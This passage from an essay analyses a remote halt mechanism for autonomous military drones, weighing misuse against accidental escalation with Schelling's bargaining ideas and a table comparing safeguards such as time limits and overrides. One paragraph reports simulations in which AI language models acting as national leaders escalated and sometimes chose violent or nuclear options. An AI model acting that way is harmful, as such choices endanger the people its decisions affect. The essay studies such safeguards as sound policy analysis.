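In this example, hostile misuse is more than twice as likely as accidental escalation, but the halt is still worth having if the weapons it freezes are expendable. Similarly, the treaty did well because Soviet cheating did little damage.

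The answer depends heavily on *a*, which nobody knows. If *a* were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the expected benefit would be 1, and the halt would not be worthwhile even with *G* at 100. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five AI language models played national decision-makers. All five escalated to some degree, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. But these simulations are weak evidence of how often real drones would start a fight by accident.

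The rule also assumes that having a halt doesn't change how anyone behaves. In this example, the halt cuts the expected loss from escalation in each crisis from 20 to 10. If the halt also reassured both navies enough that escalation started half as often, the loss would fall to 5. But the navies might instead take more risks because they expected someone to stop any fight that broke out. If escalation started twice as often, the loss would be 20, the same as without a halt.

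Schelling gives a reason to worry about a halt that a rival can trigger. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, the other driver has to yield if he sees this. An admiral could similarly press forward and leave the rival to choose between sending the halt and fighting.

The chance of misuse probably depends on *G* too, since a rival has more reason to freeze weapons that matter. If raising *G* from 100 to 300 also raised *m* from 0.05 to 0.15, the loss would rise from 6 to 48, rather than to 18. The rule also leaves out the money spent on receivers and inspections, and any weakening of deterrence, since a rival has less to fear from weapons it can switch off.

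Finally, the rule treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a large chance of a small one. Governments may not see them as equal, if Bundy was right that a president would want destruct codes to carry no risk at all.

### Testing the designs

Each safeguard reduces the harm from a wrongful halt but makes the halt less useful to the rival. The table adds the safeguards one at a time, keeping *a* at 0.02 and *L* at 1,000. The other inputs are guesses, so only the direction of the changes matters.

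| Halt | *s* | *m* | *f* | *G* | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every weapon, including retaliatory forces | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 12 | 60 |
| Leaves out retaliatory forces | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 300 | 10 | 18 |
| Also stops both forces together | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 300 | 8 | 9 |
| Also lasts only ten minutes, once a day | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100 | 6 | 3 |
| Also lets the owner override it at once | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 30 | 2 | 0.9 |

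**Leaving out retaliatory forces** does the most good, because the owner could still retaliate against a nuclear attack even if it lost its drones. But the rival could not then stop a nuclear missile launched by mistake, the accident it has most reason to fear.

The boundary of the halt may also be hard to draw. In *Swords and Shields*, Kallenborn discusses whether networks of sensors and uncrewed vehicles could one day find missile submarines, though he expects the reality to be more complicated. A drone that protects a submarine from such a network is arguably part of the second-strike force, so its owner would want to exempt it from the halt. The rival would most like to stop drones that hunt submarines, but their owner could claim they were there to protect something. Schelling observes that informal limits last longer when they are simple and all-or-nothing. A halt that covered everything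 in the air and nothing under water would be crude, but officers on both sides would understand it.

If the halt stops both sides' drones, a rival gains less from using it to freeze a fleet, though it could still attack with crewed ships and aircraft. But the rival would also be less willing to trigger the halt when it is winning, or when it needs its drones to defend against someone else, so the halt would stop fewer accidental battles.

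The two fleets could reduce the danger of cheating by stopping in stages. Schelling imagines two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other gives the same. Each may be tempted to cheat once the other has paid, so they split the money into many small payments and take turns. Two fleets of 200 drones could stop 20 at a time, with each waiting for the other to do the same before stopping more. A cheater would gain an advantage of only 20 drones. But if each stage took a second, stopping both fleets would take ten seconds, half as long as the battle in the strait, and many of the drones would be gone by the end.

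A ten-minute pause gives an admiral little time to decide, but it is thirty times as long as that battle, so it is safe only if the other side's weapons stop too. Schelling considers an enemy who offers to surrender in the middle of a nuclear war, when even a one-hour pause might help one side. Believing a false offer would be disastrous, and so would ignoring a real one. An automatic pause spares commanders from having to decide in the first few seconds whether to trust the enemy, but they still have to decide when the pause ends.

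The rival loses assurance that the fighting will not start again. The same software would still be running in the same drones, so people would have to change its instructions or move the fleets apart before the ten minutes ended. They could do that only if they had already agreed whom to call and what to ask for. Schelling wanted the Americans and the Soviets to make such arrangements before a crisis, and to keep inspectors close enough to reach the scene of an accident within hours.

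**Limits on repeated use.** A ten-minute limit on each halt gives little protection if the rival can send another command as soon as the halt ends and keep the fleet frozen indefinitely. Allowing each side one halt a day would prevent this, but the rival then couldn't stop a second accident that day, and an outsider could use up the day's halt with a forged command. A commander might also save the only halt for a worse emergency and then use it too late.

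The limit should probably not apply to peacetime tests. Schelling recommends small bargains as practice for larger ones, because they let each side show that it understands the value of keeping its word. Regular tests would provide such practice, and would also reveal broken receivers and the clumsier kinds of cheating.

If the owner can override a halt at once, a forged or hostile command does little harm. But Schelling notes that a threat is less believable when the other side can see a loophole in it, and the same is true of a promise. Frankel's disable code was acceptable because his system only had to stop launches that the owner did not want. In a flash war, officers who saw their drones freeze might think an attack had begun and cancel the halt when both sides most needed it. If software could cancel it, the fighting might resume before anyone had noticed the pause. In the table, an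 instant override reduces the benefit of a halt by more than it reduces the harm.

A slower override might keep more of the benefit. Suppose only a senior officer could cancel the halt, and the drones then sent the rival an automatic warning two minutes before the cancellation took effect. The owner could always get its weapons back, and the rival would have two minutes to call, pull its drones away or prepare to restart them. The treaty's withdrawal clause gave a similar warning, six months ahead. The owner would still be exposed for those two minutes if the rival's drones had not really stopped.
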